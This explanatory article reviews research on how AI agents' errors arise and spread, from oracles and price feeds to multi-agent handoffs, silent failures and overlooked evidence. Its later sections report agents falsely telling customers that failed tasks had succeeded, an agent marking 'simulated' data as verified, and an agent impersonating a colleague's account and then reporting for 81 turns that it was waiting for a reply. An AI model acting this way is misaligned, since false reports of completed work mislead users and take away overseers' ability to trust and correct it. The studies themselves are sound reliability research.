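Some contracts depend on facts that no price feed supplies. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if, say, a given candidate wins an election. Someone has to read the rules and the news and decide what happened. The prediction market Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it within a set period. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on disputed answers. Developers are now testing whether language models can do some of this work.

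In May 2026, Kota tested three older models on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and a small OpenAI model, which the thesis calls GPT-5 Nano in its text and GPT-4o in its tables. All three received the same packet of up to ten web sources for each question. Individually they answered 81% to 82% correctly. A vote that gave more weight to confident answers reached 83.4%, but accuracy varied widely by subject:

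| Type of question | Questions | Correct, weighted vote | Models disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial markets | 30 | 93.3% | 13.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 13.0% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 11.7% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 24.4% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% | 28.6% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1% | 18.6% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 20.0% |

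Sports and election results are usually clear and widely reported. Questions about cryptocurrencies and companies more often depended on exact prices, ambiguous rules or thin evidence.

Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority of three models with 82% accuracy would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. All three models gave the same wrong answer to 114 of the 203 questions that the simple majority got wrong.

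Part of the reason is that the models used the same evidence, like price reporters who all read the same exchange. One question was whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, had risen above 6,699.99 during a period that ended on January 1, 2026. It had, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered no because they treated the lack of a report as evidence that the index had not risen that high.

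Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and change their answers. Accuracy in this version was only 76.1%. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading the others, but the counts in the thesis don't support that explanation. The models changed only 88 answers after the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two. Most of the gap must already have existed in their first answers, and Kota doesn't explain why.

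Agreement between the models was still a useful signal. When they agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.9% of the time, compared with only 57.8% for the majority answer when they split. Kota proposes automatically settling only the questions on which the models agree with high confidence, which would leave just over half to people. Of the 563 questions settled automatically, 12 would still have been answered wrongly.

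In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models with web search on harder cases, 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed. They ran each model three times per question and compared its most common answer with UMA's final decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%. The two versions of GPT-4o agreed less often, at 78.4% and 71.4%.

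These figures measure agreement with UMA, whose decisions may be wrong or concern questions with no clear answer. One disputed question, with over $200 million in trading, was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and people disagreed about whether this was a suit until UMA decided it was not. The models may also have seen some of the decisions, because the only safeguard was a prompt instruction to ignore information published after the vote. Wen and colleagues do not report agreement rates by subject, though sports, politics and cryptocurrency accounted for about 69% of the disputes they collected.

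When models were asked to predict from a question's rules whether it would be disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator therefore cannot rely on this method to pick out the questions that will need a person.

### Range limits, age limits and second feeds

A range limit rejects values outside set bounds. Even a very loose limit would have stopped Moonwell from accepting a price about 2,000 times too low. A limit would also have helped in November 2025, when a feed valued one token at about 1.65 million ether. An attacker used that price to borrow from Moonwell within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

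Aave's error was much smaller, so a limit wide enough for ordinary swings in the dollar price of ether could have let it through. The rate between wstETH and ether is much steadier, and Chaos Labs says it changes by 0.06% to 0.08% in a week. A sudden fall of 2.85% equals about 40 weeks of normal change, and the rate normally rises. Chaos Labs plans to reject any update that would put the cap below the current rate plus an allowance for growth, which would have stopped the March update.

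An age limit rejects values that are too old. If a feed should update at least once an hour, a program that finds a three-hour-old value can conclude that the feed has stopped. The program cannot reject a value just because it hasn't changed, since the true price may not have moved. An age limit works only if the timestamp is right. On Aave, the timestamp was only seven days old, but the ratio stored with it was far below the rate on that date.

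A second feed can expose an error that looks plausible on its own. Rekt reports that an outside group, LTV Protocol, was the first to publicly point out the Aave error, by comparing Aave's rate of about 1.19 with the market's 1.2288. Even when two feeds have different sources, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong, so the program needs a rule for handling disagreements.

### Pauses and the cost of a false stop

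One possible rule is to pause, but the pause has to block the harmful action in time. The Defiant reports that Moonwell's contributors noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the limit on new borrowing. Liquidations of existing loans continued because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Aave also restricted new borrowing, but its liquidations had ended after about two minutes. Only an automatic pause on liquidations could have protected those borrowers.

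Such a pause does harm if the price is correct. Suppose that wstETH really loses 10% of its value against ether while liquidations are on hold. The 100 wstETH in the invented loan are then worth 110.6 ether, 4.4 less than the debt, and the lenders bear the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. When Aave users asked for an automatic pause, Chaos Labs objected that CAPO sometimes has to hold the price below the market rate, because someone may have manipulated the market rate. A program that treats every such gap as an error could disable the protection during an attack.

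Whether to stop depends on the size of the two losses. Let q be the probability that a suspicious price is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong price, and C the loss from stopping when the price is right. Stopping costs less on average if qL is greater than (1 − q)C, which means

q > C / (L + C)

For the invented loan, L is about 2 ether and C is 4.4, so a pause is worthwhile only if the price is at least 69% likely to be wrong. The workshop's purchasing agent, by contrast, can usually wait a day when the exchange rate looks doubtful and still have enough bearings, so even a modest suspicion justifies a pause.

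## How errors change as agents pass work to one another

Some systems divide a job among several agents. The workshop might have one agent that collects prices, a second that works out what each wheel costs and a third that writes a monthly report for the owner. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The receiving agent often gets only the finished text, without the web page or feed behind it, so it has less to check a number against than the agent that first read the number. It may also turn the number into something else, such as a percentage or an explanation.

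### From a wrong cost to an approved report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, illustrate this with a report on the aircraft maker Boeing, written by four agents in sequence:

1. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings. It gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion.
2. The Analyst sees only the Researcher's text. It calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year.
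3. The Writer turns the numbers into prose and links the rise to supply chain disruptions.
4. The Reviewer has no source documents. It checks that the report is consistent with itself and approves it.

Growth of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, costs fell by about 4%, and the report explains an increase that never happened. Correcting only the $71.2 billion in the final text would leave the growth rate and the explanation in place.

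### Detection at each stage

To measure how well such errors can be detected, Singh and Pawar built this pipeline with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They gave it 140 questions about real company filings and planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output, two or three per question. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The Boeing figure is only 12.8% too high, so it seems to be an illustration rather than one of the 346.

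Two checkers then examined each agent's output. One was a GPT-4o judge that looked for suspicious claims without knowing the correct figures. The other was an ordinary program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output examined | Errors the judge flagged | Errors the program flagged | Errors flagged by either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
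| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The Reviewer changed little, because it edited the text without transforming it.

Some of the decline may occur simply because the Writer leaves out wrong figures, so neither checker can flag them. Singh and Pawar do not separate missing figures from disguised ones. In their later experiment, which used a different model and no checks, about a third of the planted figures were missing from the Writer's text.

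Four other models judged the Researcher's output. Llama 3 70B flagged 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. All four found wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts. A judge can often detect an absurd percentage, but a cost of $71.2 billion looks as plausible for Boeing as one of $63.1 billion.

### Checks at the handoffs

A boundary gate is a check placed at a handoff, before the next agent uses the data. Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the pipeline, now running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. The end check and the gates used the same number-matching program. When a gate found a wrong figure, it added a correction for the next agent to use.

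| | No check | Check at the end | Boundary gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The quality score measured only whether a report was internally consistent, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well. The gates intervened 266 times. In 87 of those cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agents did not supply the right one. Only one intervention rejected a correct number.

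Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their comparison does not isolate timing. The check at the end could only detect errors, not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number of errors that survived. The 2.3-point difference between having this check and having none is probably due to chance.

A fairer test would let a final check repair the report using the same correct figures. In the first experiment, the matching program flagged 91.9% of the errors in the Researcher's text and 67.1% of those in the final text. Checking early therefore has an advantage, but a final check that could make corrections might also have removed many errors. The 8.3% growth rate and the supply chain explanation would have been harder to remove.

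The gates also had reference values that a deployed system may lack. A company could check the Researcher's figures against the original filings, but the workshop has no such reference for its stock count.

### Why the survival formula does not fit

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for the share of errors that survive a chain of gates. If a share s₁ of errors escapes the first gate, s₂ the second and s₃ the third, then

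survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the gates missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted a number. But the published rates are also unsuitable for the formula, which requires the share of errors each gate missed among those that had escaped the earlier gates. The published rates are shares of all 346 errors, including those an earlier gate had already flagged.

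The first gate flagged 261 of the 346 errors and missed 85. If the formula were right, the other two gates would have found about 48 of those 85, but they found only five. All three gates therefore missed 80 errors, or 23.1% of the total, more than twice the share the formula predicts. Fewer than 80 remained in the final reports, probably because later agents happened to drop some of the wrong figures.

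These counts understate how much the gates helped. For each agent, the next table shows how often the planted figures still appeared in its output and how many of the 346 errors the following gate flagged.

| Agent | Figure present, no checks | Figure present, with gates | Flagged by the next gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% |
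| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | no gate |

The first gate flagged three quarters of the errors, yet the Analyst still repeated 70.2% of the planted figures, so it often failed to act on a correction. The second gate flagged 179 errors, at least 174 of which the first gate had already found. After this second warning, the share of planted figures in the text fell to 24.6%. Similarly, in Serval's experiment with a running count, a reminder before every message worked much better than a single reminder.

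Singh and Pawar advise developers to invest in the first gate and consider the third not worth adding when resources are limited. The third gate's rate was low, at 10.7%, partly because few wrong figures were left for it to find. To measure what each gate contributes, researchers would have to remove the gates one at a time, which this experiment did not do.

### A chain in which errors declined

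Another 2026 study, *Hallucination Cascade* by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, found that errors became less common as text passed along a chain. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much of each answer lacked support, based on reference facts and a language model's judgment. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

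The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them and made another 19.4% less wrong. It left the errors in 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. Most of the remaining claims disappeared, and in 3.8% of cases an agent made a correct claim wrong or removed it needlessly.

The order of the models explains part of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents, and Llama's equals the average for third agents. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went last in the main runs, so the final score could be lower simply because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims.

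Another test ran the models in all six possible orders, which helps to separate the two effects. The last model clearly matters, since chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. But GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it answered first, so it did better when it had other agents' answers to work from.

Unsupported claims became fewer along the three-agent chains, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, because agents removed some true details along with the false ones. A comparison method that gave a model retrieved documents reached an accuracy of 0.815.

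Agents in the two studies had different chances to correct a mistake. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and the questions were about well-known subjects. A model can use its training to correct a false claim about photosynthesis. Singh and Pawar's Analyst had only the Researcher's text, and a model's training is unlikely to supply one company's costs in a particular year.

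### When agents repair or spoil an answer

An agent may adopt another agent's wrong answer even when its own evidence is sufficient to answer correctly. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested five models on five sets of questions, keeping the receiving agent's evidence the same and varying only the message from the agent before it. Wrong messages overturned up to 32% of the answers that the receiver would otherwise have got right from its own evidence. In 94% of audited cases, the receiver adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. Detecting and removing wrong messages recovered part of the lost accuracy.

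Later agents can repair more answers than they spoil. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a pipeline in which a Planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an Executor worked on it and a Critic reviewed the result. As Executor, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired a wrong answer in 10.0% of cases and spoiled a correct one in 0.25%. When it was the Critic, the rates were 3.0% and 1.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also repaired more answers than they spoiled in both roles. Most unrepaired errors came from the Planner.

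The handoff method made a large difference on some tasks. Barrak compared simply passing on the previous output with a structured handoff, which checked each output and passed it on in a consistent format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6% on programming questions but stayed at about 80% on logic questions.

### What "17 times" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These factors are not ratios of failed tasks.

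The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debated one another. Hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The researchers used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets.

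They define two kinds of amplification. The first is the ratio of failure rates:

task-level amplification = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

The second kind, trace-level amplification, is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the record of each run. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are of this kind. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

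The study's average success rates confirm that 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. A single agent succeeded in 46.6% of tasks, so it failed in 53.4%. Even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often as a single agent (1 / 0.534). Independent agents succeeded in 37.0% of tasks, so they failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent (0.630 / 0.534). Teams with a coordinator succeeded in 46.3% and failed 1.01 times as often.

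*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a more general limit. If n agents work independently and any one agent's error spoils the result, the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. This is because the chance that at least one agent errs cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is np if each errs with probability p.

Kim and colleagues' independent agents never read each other's work, so "amplification" in their case does not mean that errors spread from one agent to the next. Once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency and overhead, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict how well a team performed.

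### Tasks that suit several agents

The type of task made a larger difference than these averages suggest. The table compares a single agent with a team under a coordinator:

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 32% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
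| Working in a command line | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can examine its operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and finish in three turns, while a team used much of its budget on messages. Across all tasks and team types, the average effect of using several agents was close to zero. Teams tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

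Kim and colleagues also found that agents that check one another make fewer factual errors. The three kinds of team with checking cut the error rate by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% in financial analysis. Independent agents made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. More communication did not always help. Single agents made mistakes from repeated rounding or unit conversion at a rate of 21% to 24%, compared with 18.3% for teams with a coordinator and 26.4% for hybrid teams.

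### How the agents are connected

In a hierarchy, a coordinator can compare several answers before passing one on. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in which one agent made deliberate mistakes. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in groups whose members all talked to one another and 23.7% in one-way chains. In two of the more vulnerable systems, letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

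A coordinator that accepts a false claim can send it to everyone. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim and counted how many agents came to rely on it. All of them did in teams connected through a central agent, compared with 98% where the agents communicated directly with one another and 92% in a layered chain.

Their model explains why such claims spread so far. Suppose that each agent reads messages from k others, adopts a false claim from any one of them with probability β per round, and drops a claim it has adopted with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

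kβ > δ

In the group whose members communicated directly, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. By this rule a single connection is enough, since β is far greater than δ. Agents in the other arrangements dropped the claim even less often.

Combining several outputs works better if their errors are independent. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) models each output as the correct value plus a random error. Averaging k independent outputs divides the typical size of the error by √k. A chain that relies on one agent at each step should therefore build up twice as much error as a system that averages four outputs. In the experiment, the chain built up 1.77 times as much error as agents connected through a hub and 1.69 times as much as agents that were all connected to one another.

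Averaging does not remove an error that all the agents share. Yu, Lu and colleagues gave false information either to one agent or to every agent that read the shared input (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, November 2026). They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including chains, votes and debates. An error given to one agent lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while an error in the shared input lowered it by about 16 to 27. For the workshop, a wrong exchange rate that every agent reads could do more harm than one agent's arithmetic mistake.

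Stronger models may not solve this problem. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that safety depends on how agents interact, reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that a capable model's mistakes are harder for other agents to resist because its explanations are more persuasive. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement when the information was correct, but the accuracy of its teams still fell by 21 to 33 points when all their agents received the same error.

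## Why the errors go unnoticed

A wrong exchange rate can distort an order, a cost estimate and a monthly report before anyone notices it. In a silent failure like this, no usable warning reaches a person. The agent may have read nothing that contradicts the error, or it may have read something that does and continued anyway.

When the workshop agent's notes show 30 bearings and the shelf holds 300, all of its other files may agree with the notes, so it can't find the error by checking them. But if the supplier's message about Friday's delivery is still in the mailbox, the agent has evidence against the notes as soon as it opens that message.

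### Silent failures in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs. The assistant connects language models to OpenClaw, the program behind Summer Yue's email agent, and exchanges messages with its owner through chat apps. It has run on one Mac since March 2026 and has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing daily digests. By June it had 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 checks that it followed its own rules.

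The incidents date from April 9 to June 2. In each one, the assistant failed for a time while all its automatic indicators showed normal operation. Wu gives the length of these silences as 13 hours to 60 days, although one incident was a nine-hour outage. Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer or an app behaves in an unexpected way | 1 | A chat app collapsed messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
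| The design rests on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places |
| A program drops an error or removes its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner as "Bad Gateway" |
| The system turns bad input into a believable falsehood | 4 | An error message became a report about a crisis |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the problem | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

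Errors went unnoticed longest at the connections between parts of the system, such as the one between a finished job and the schedule that should have started it. Each part can pass its own tests while nobody tests the connection.

### Checks that share the designer's assumption

A test compares a program's behavior with what the test writer expects. If the programmer and the test writer make the same wrong assumption, the program passes. In one incident, a program looked for a file in three places, but on the live system the file was somewhere else. The program then ran without its usual filter for five days. The tests had passed because the layout of their sample files was based on the same wrong assumption.

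Another incident involved non-standard output. A program split a model's answer into fields by counting lines, with three lines to an item. The model occasionally left out a line, which shifted every later field by one place. The table shows how this would affect an invented parts list in which each item has a name, a price and a row of dashes:

| Field the program expects | Complete output | Output without the first price |
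| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of first part | Bearing A | Bearing A |
| Price of first part | €2.10 | dashes |
| Row of dashes | dashes | Bearing B |
| Name of second part | Bearing B | €2.40 |
| Price of second part | €2.40 | dashes |
| Row of dashes | dashes | Bearing C |

In Wu's system, users received messages with a separator where the title should have been. The program accepted any line of text as a title, so nothing crashed. Wu now requires programs to find each field by its label, never by its position.

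For months, 67 of the checks ran no code, because the program meant to run them looked for the code under the wrong name, found nothing, and recorded a pass. The operators discovered this when they broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed. In a related incident, a summary counted only checks with the result "fail". Checks that crashed had the result "error", so the summary left them out and listed the system as following all its rules.

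### Warnings lost between components

A warning can also lose its useful details before it reaches a person. The assistant's evening digest failed on two consecutive days, and the owner received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a general notice that one server had a problem with another. The digest had failed because daytime jobs had used up the backup model provider's free quota.

The provider's reply contained this information, but one program wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the next ignored the text inside, and the last reduced what remained to a number and a standard phrase. Handoffs between agents can hide errors similarly, for example when an agent converts a false figure into a percentage.

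The 60-day silence concerned backups to an external disk. The Mac's security system was blocking scheduled programs from accessing the disk, and the operators tested and rejected six other explanations before finding this. It was also blocking their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the assistant recorded as normal. The tools now record whether an empty result means that there was nothing to find or that the tool lacked permission to check.

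An agent running on OpenClaw wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, treating it as an ordinary notes file, but OpenClaw reserves that file. Any text in it prompts the model to reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention, and OpenClaw deletes that code from outgoing messages. The owner therefore received no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

### How an error message became a news report

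A false but well-written message gives a system's owner less reason for suspicion than silence does, because an owner who hears nothing may notice that something is missing. Wu calls a system "fail-plausible" if it turns an internal error into coherent but false output.

The clearest case involved a nightly job that looks for connections among about 290 notes. A model first extracts the main points from the notes, and a second step combines them into a digest. One night the job went wrong as follows:

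1. Text collected from an outside source contained a malformed character, half of a two-part code that is invalid on its own.
2. The character stopped a program while it was writing a request to the model, which left the request incomplete.
3. The receiving program rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". JSON is the format the request should have had.
4. The job's logging function printed this message to the channel that also carried the job's results.
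5. The next program took everything on that channel as results and stored the error messages as if they were points from the notes.
6. The model in the second step looked for a common theme in this material and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
7. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

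The malformed character was the fault, the stored messages were the error, and the false digest was the failure. Wu suggests that trouble at a platform was the most likely story to fit a set of error codes, but did not test this. The most important repair was sending diagnostic messages to a separate channel, which breaks the chain at the fourth step.

Two other incidents began with text in the wrong place. In one, the assistant stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. In the other, the model received a true list of research papers as background, with no label explaining what the list was. It inferred from the list that the owner's project had released a new version, and the release was announced in a digest.

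### Who noticed, and what the audit prevented

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The clues were ordinary, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that never arrived. The automated tests discovered almost none, but this is partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a problem that a test caught in time would not have become a silent failure.

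Wu also found that the system's rule checks would have prevented none of the first 15 incidents, although they gave a partial early warning in two. In 12 of the 15, the checks did not cover that kind of problem. After each incident the operators added new checks, which in 13 cases at least partly blocked the same class of failure from then on.

The zero has the same selection problem as the figure for tests, since Wu's list leaves out anything the checks stopped. The operators wrote the new checks with the 13 incidents in mind, which makes that result less surprising. It shows that checks can keep a known problem from returning, but it is weak evidence that they would catch problems nobody has thought of.

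All of this evidence comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Wu and Claude, which helped to build the assistant and draft the paper, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The list also omits any failures that were still unnoticed in June, and these may have lasted longer than 60 days.

### Contrary evidence in 95 failed runs

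Most of Wu's incidents arose in the software around the models. Wang, Wen and colleagues, who applied the terms fault, error and failure to language-model agents, looked at what the agents had read. Their November 2026 study covers 95 failed runs, mostly attempts to answer research questions, by six multi-agent systems. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure and any evidence against the resulting error that appeared before the failure.

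Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed.

Evidence against the error was present in 68 runs (72%). In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but no agent acted on it. The agents never mentioned it in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and continued unchanged. In one of those 19, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

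Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run from another collection. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the results it received during the run showed what had gone wrong.

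Noticing a problem was not enough to fix it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error and only four removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent soon got stuck again. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs.

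The sample contains only failed runs, which explains part of this result. If a response had removed the error completely, the run might well have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The agent systems were also older, from collections described in 2025 papers.

Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and the study reports no human check of its judgments about evidence. Its judgments about where the faults began are easier to assess, because people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases.

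### Missing evidence and ignored evidence

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs by agents that wrote and ran code in a terminal. The agents used seven models from 2025. Claude drafted the annotations, and people checked and finalized them.

Signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Where signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. This does not prove that ignoring the signs caused the failures, because the signs may have been harder to interpret in difficult tasks.

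Errors can also go unnoticed because evidence of them is missing. In one of these runs, an agent tried to move into the folder that held a code repository. The command had no effect and printed nothing, which the agent took as a sign of success. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, 21 steps after the mistake, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

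This agent needed new evidence, which it could have obtained by running a command that prints the current folder. Reading more carefully would not have helped, because it had no evidence of the error to read. When an agent has the evidence but ignores it, a second reader or a rule that forces the agent to respond to it may be enough to catch the error.

In the failed runs, the decisive mistake typically came at step 7 and the first visible sign around step 16. By contrast, when the agents studied by Duan and colleagues recognized an error, they usually did so about one step after making it. An agent that doesn't notice a mistake almost immediately may not notice it until a later action fails.

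Agents rarely notice a mistake without outside help. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* examined 2,518 runs and found that agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one. They noticed it without an error message in only about one run in seven. With failing tests to alert them, software agents solved 72% of their tasks despite overlooking 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning. Of the failed software and computer-use runs, 84% ended on a step that looked correct.

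An observer also needs to know the goal to recognize some errors, such as a website in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. It identified 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the name of the task and 29% when also given the requirements.

### Why an agent may disregard what it reads

An agent may ignore evidence because it expects its action to work and does not revise that expectation when it reads the result. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call this belief inertia in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They collected 100 cases from ALFWorld, the simulated household, in which small trained models overlooked new information. For example, an agent might see a knife on the counter and then go looking for one.

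The researchers measured what a model "believed" by asking it yes-or-no questions, such as whether the key was in the box, and comparing how strongly it favored each answer. Before acting, the models had no strong preference. After acting but before seeing the result, they strongly favored the wrong answer. Seeing the result weakened that preference only slightly.

When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the context, the models favored the right answer and completed more tasks. This suggests that the false belief had held them back. But the researchers had selected cases in which the agents ignored the evidence, so the experiment does not show how common the problem is. Larger models may also behave differently.

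In another experiment, agents stated what they expected, compared it with the result and then updated a written description of the situation. This raised success rates in every test, but by widely varying amounts. For DeepSeek V3.2, which already reasoned before each action, the gain in ALFWorld was at most 2.2 percentage points. One small trained model improved from 13.7% to 45.3% on new tasks in ScienceWorld, the set of simulated school experiments.

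An agent may also accept one correction and ignore another in the same text. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's memory recorded that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected its location but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates, despite repeated observations that the pot was empty.

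### Failed tasks reported as successes

Even a person who reads an agent's final message may not notice that anything went wrong. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The simulation checks the final state of the database, so it can reveal that a refund never happened even if the agent told the customer it had.

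The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 48% of the failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks. Telecom was the only area where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This may have discouraged false claims, but telecom may also differ in other ways. Rates also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

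Advani then asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to distinguish false successes from real ones. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models tended to rate runs as less suspicious when they ended in confident language, which false successes also contain.

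A simple program trained on word patterns scored 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse.

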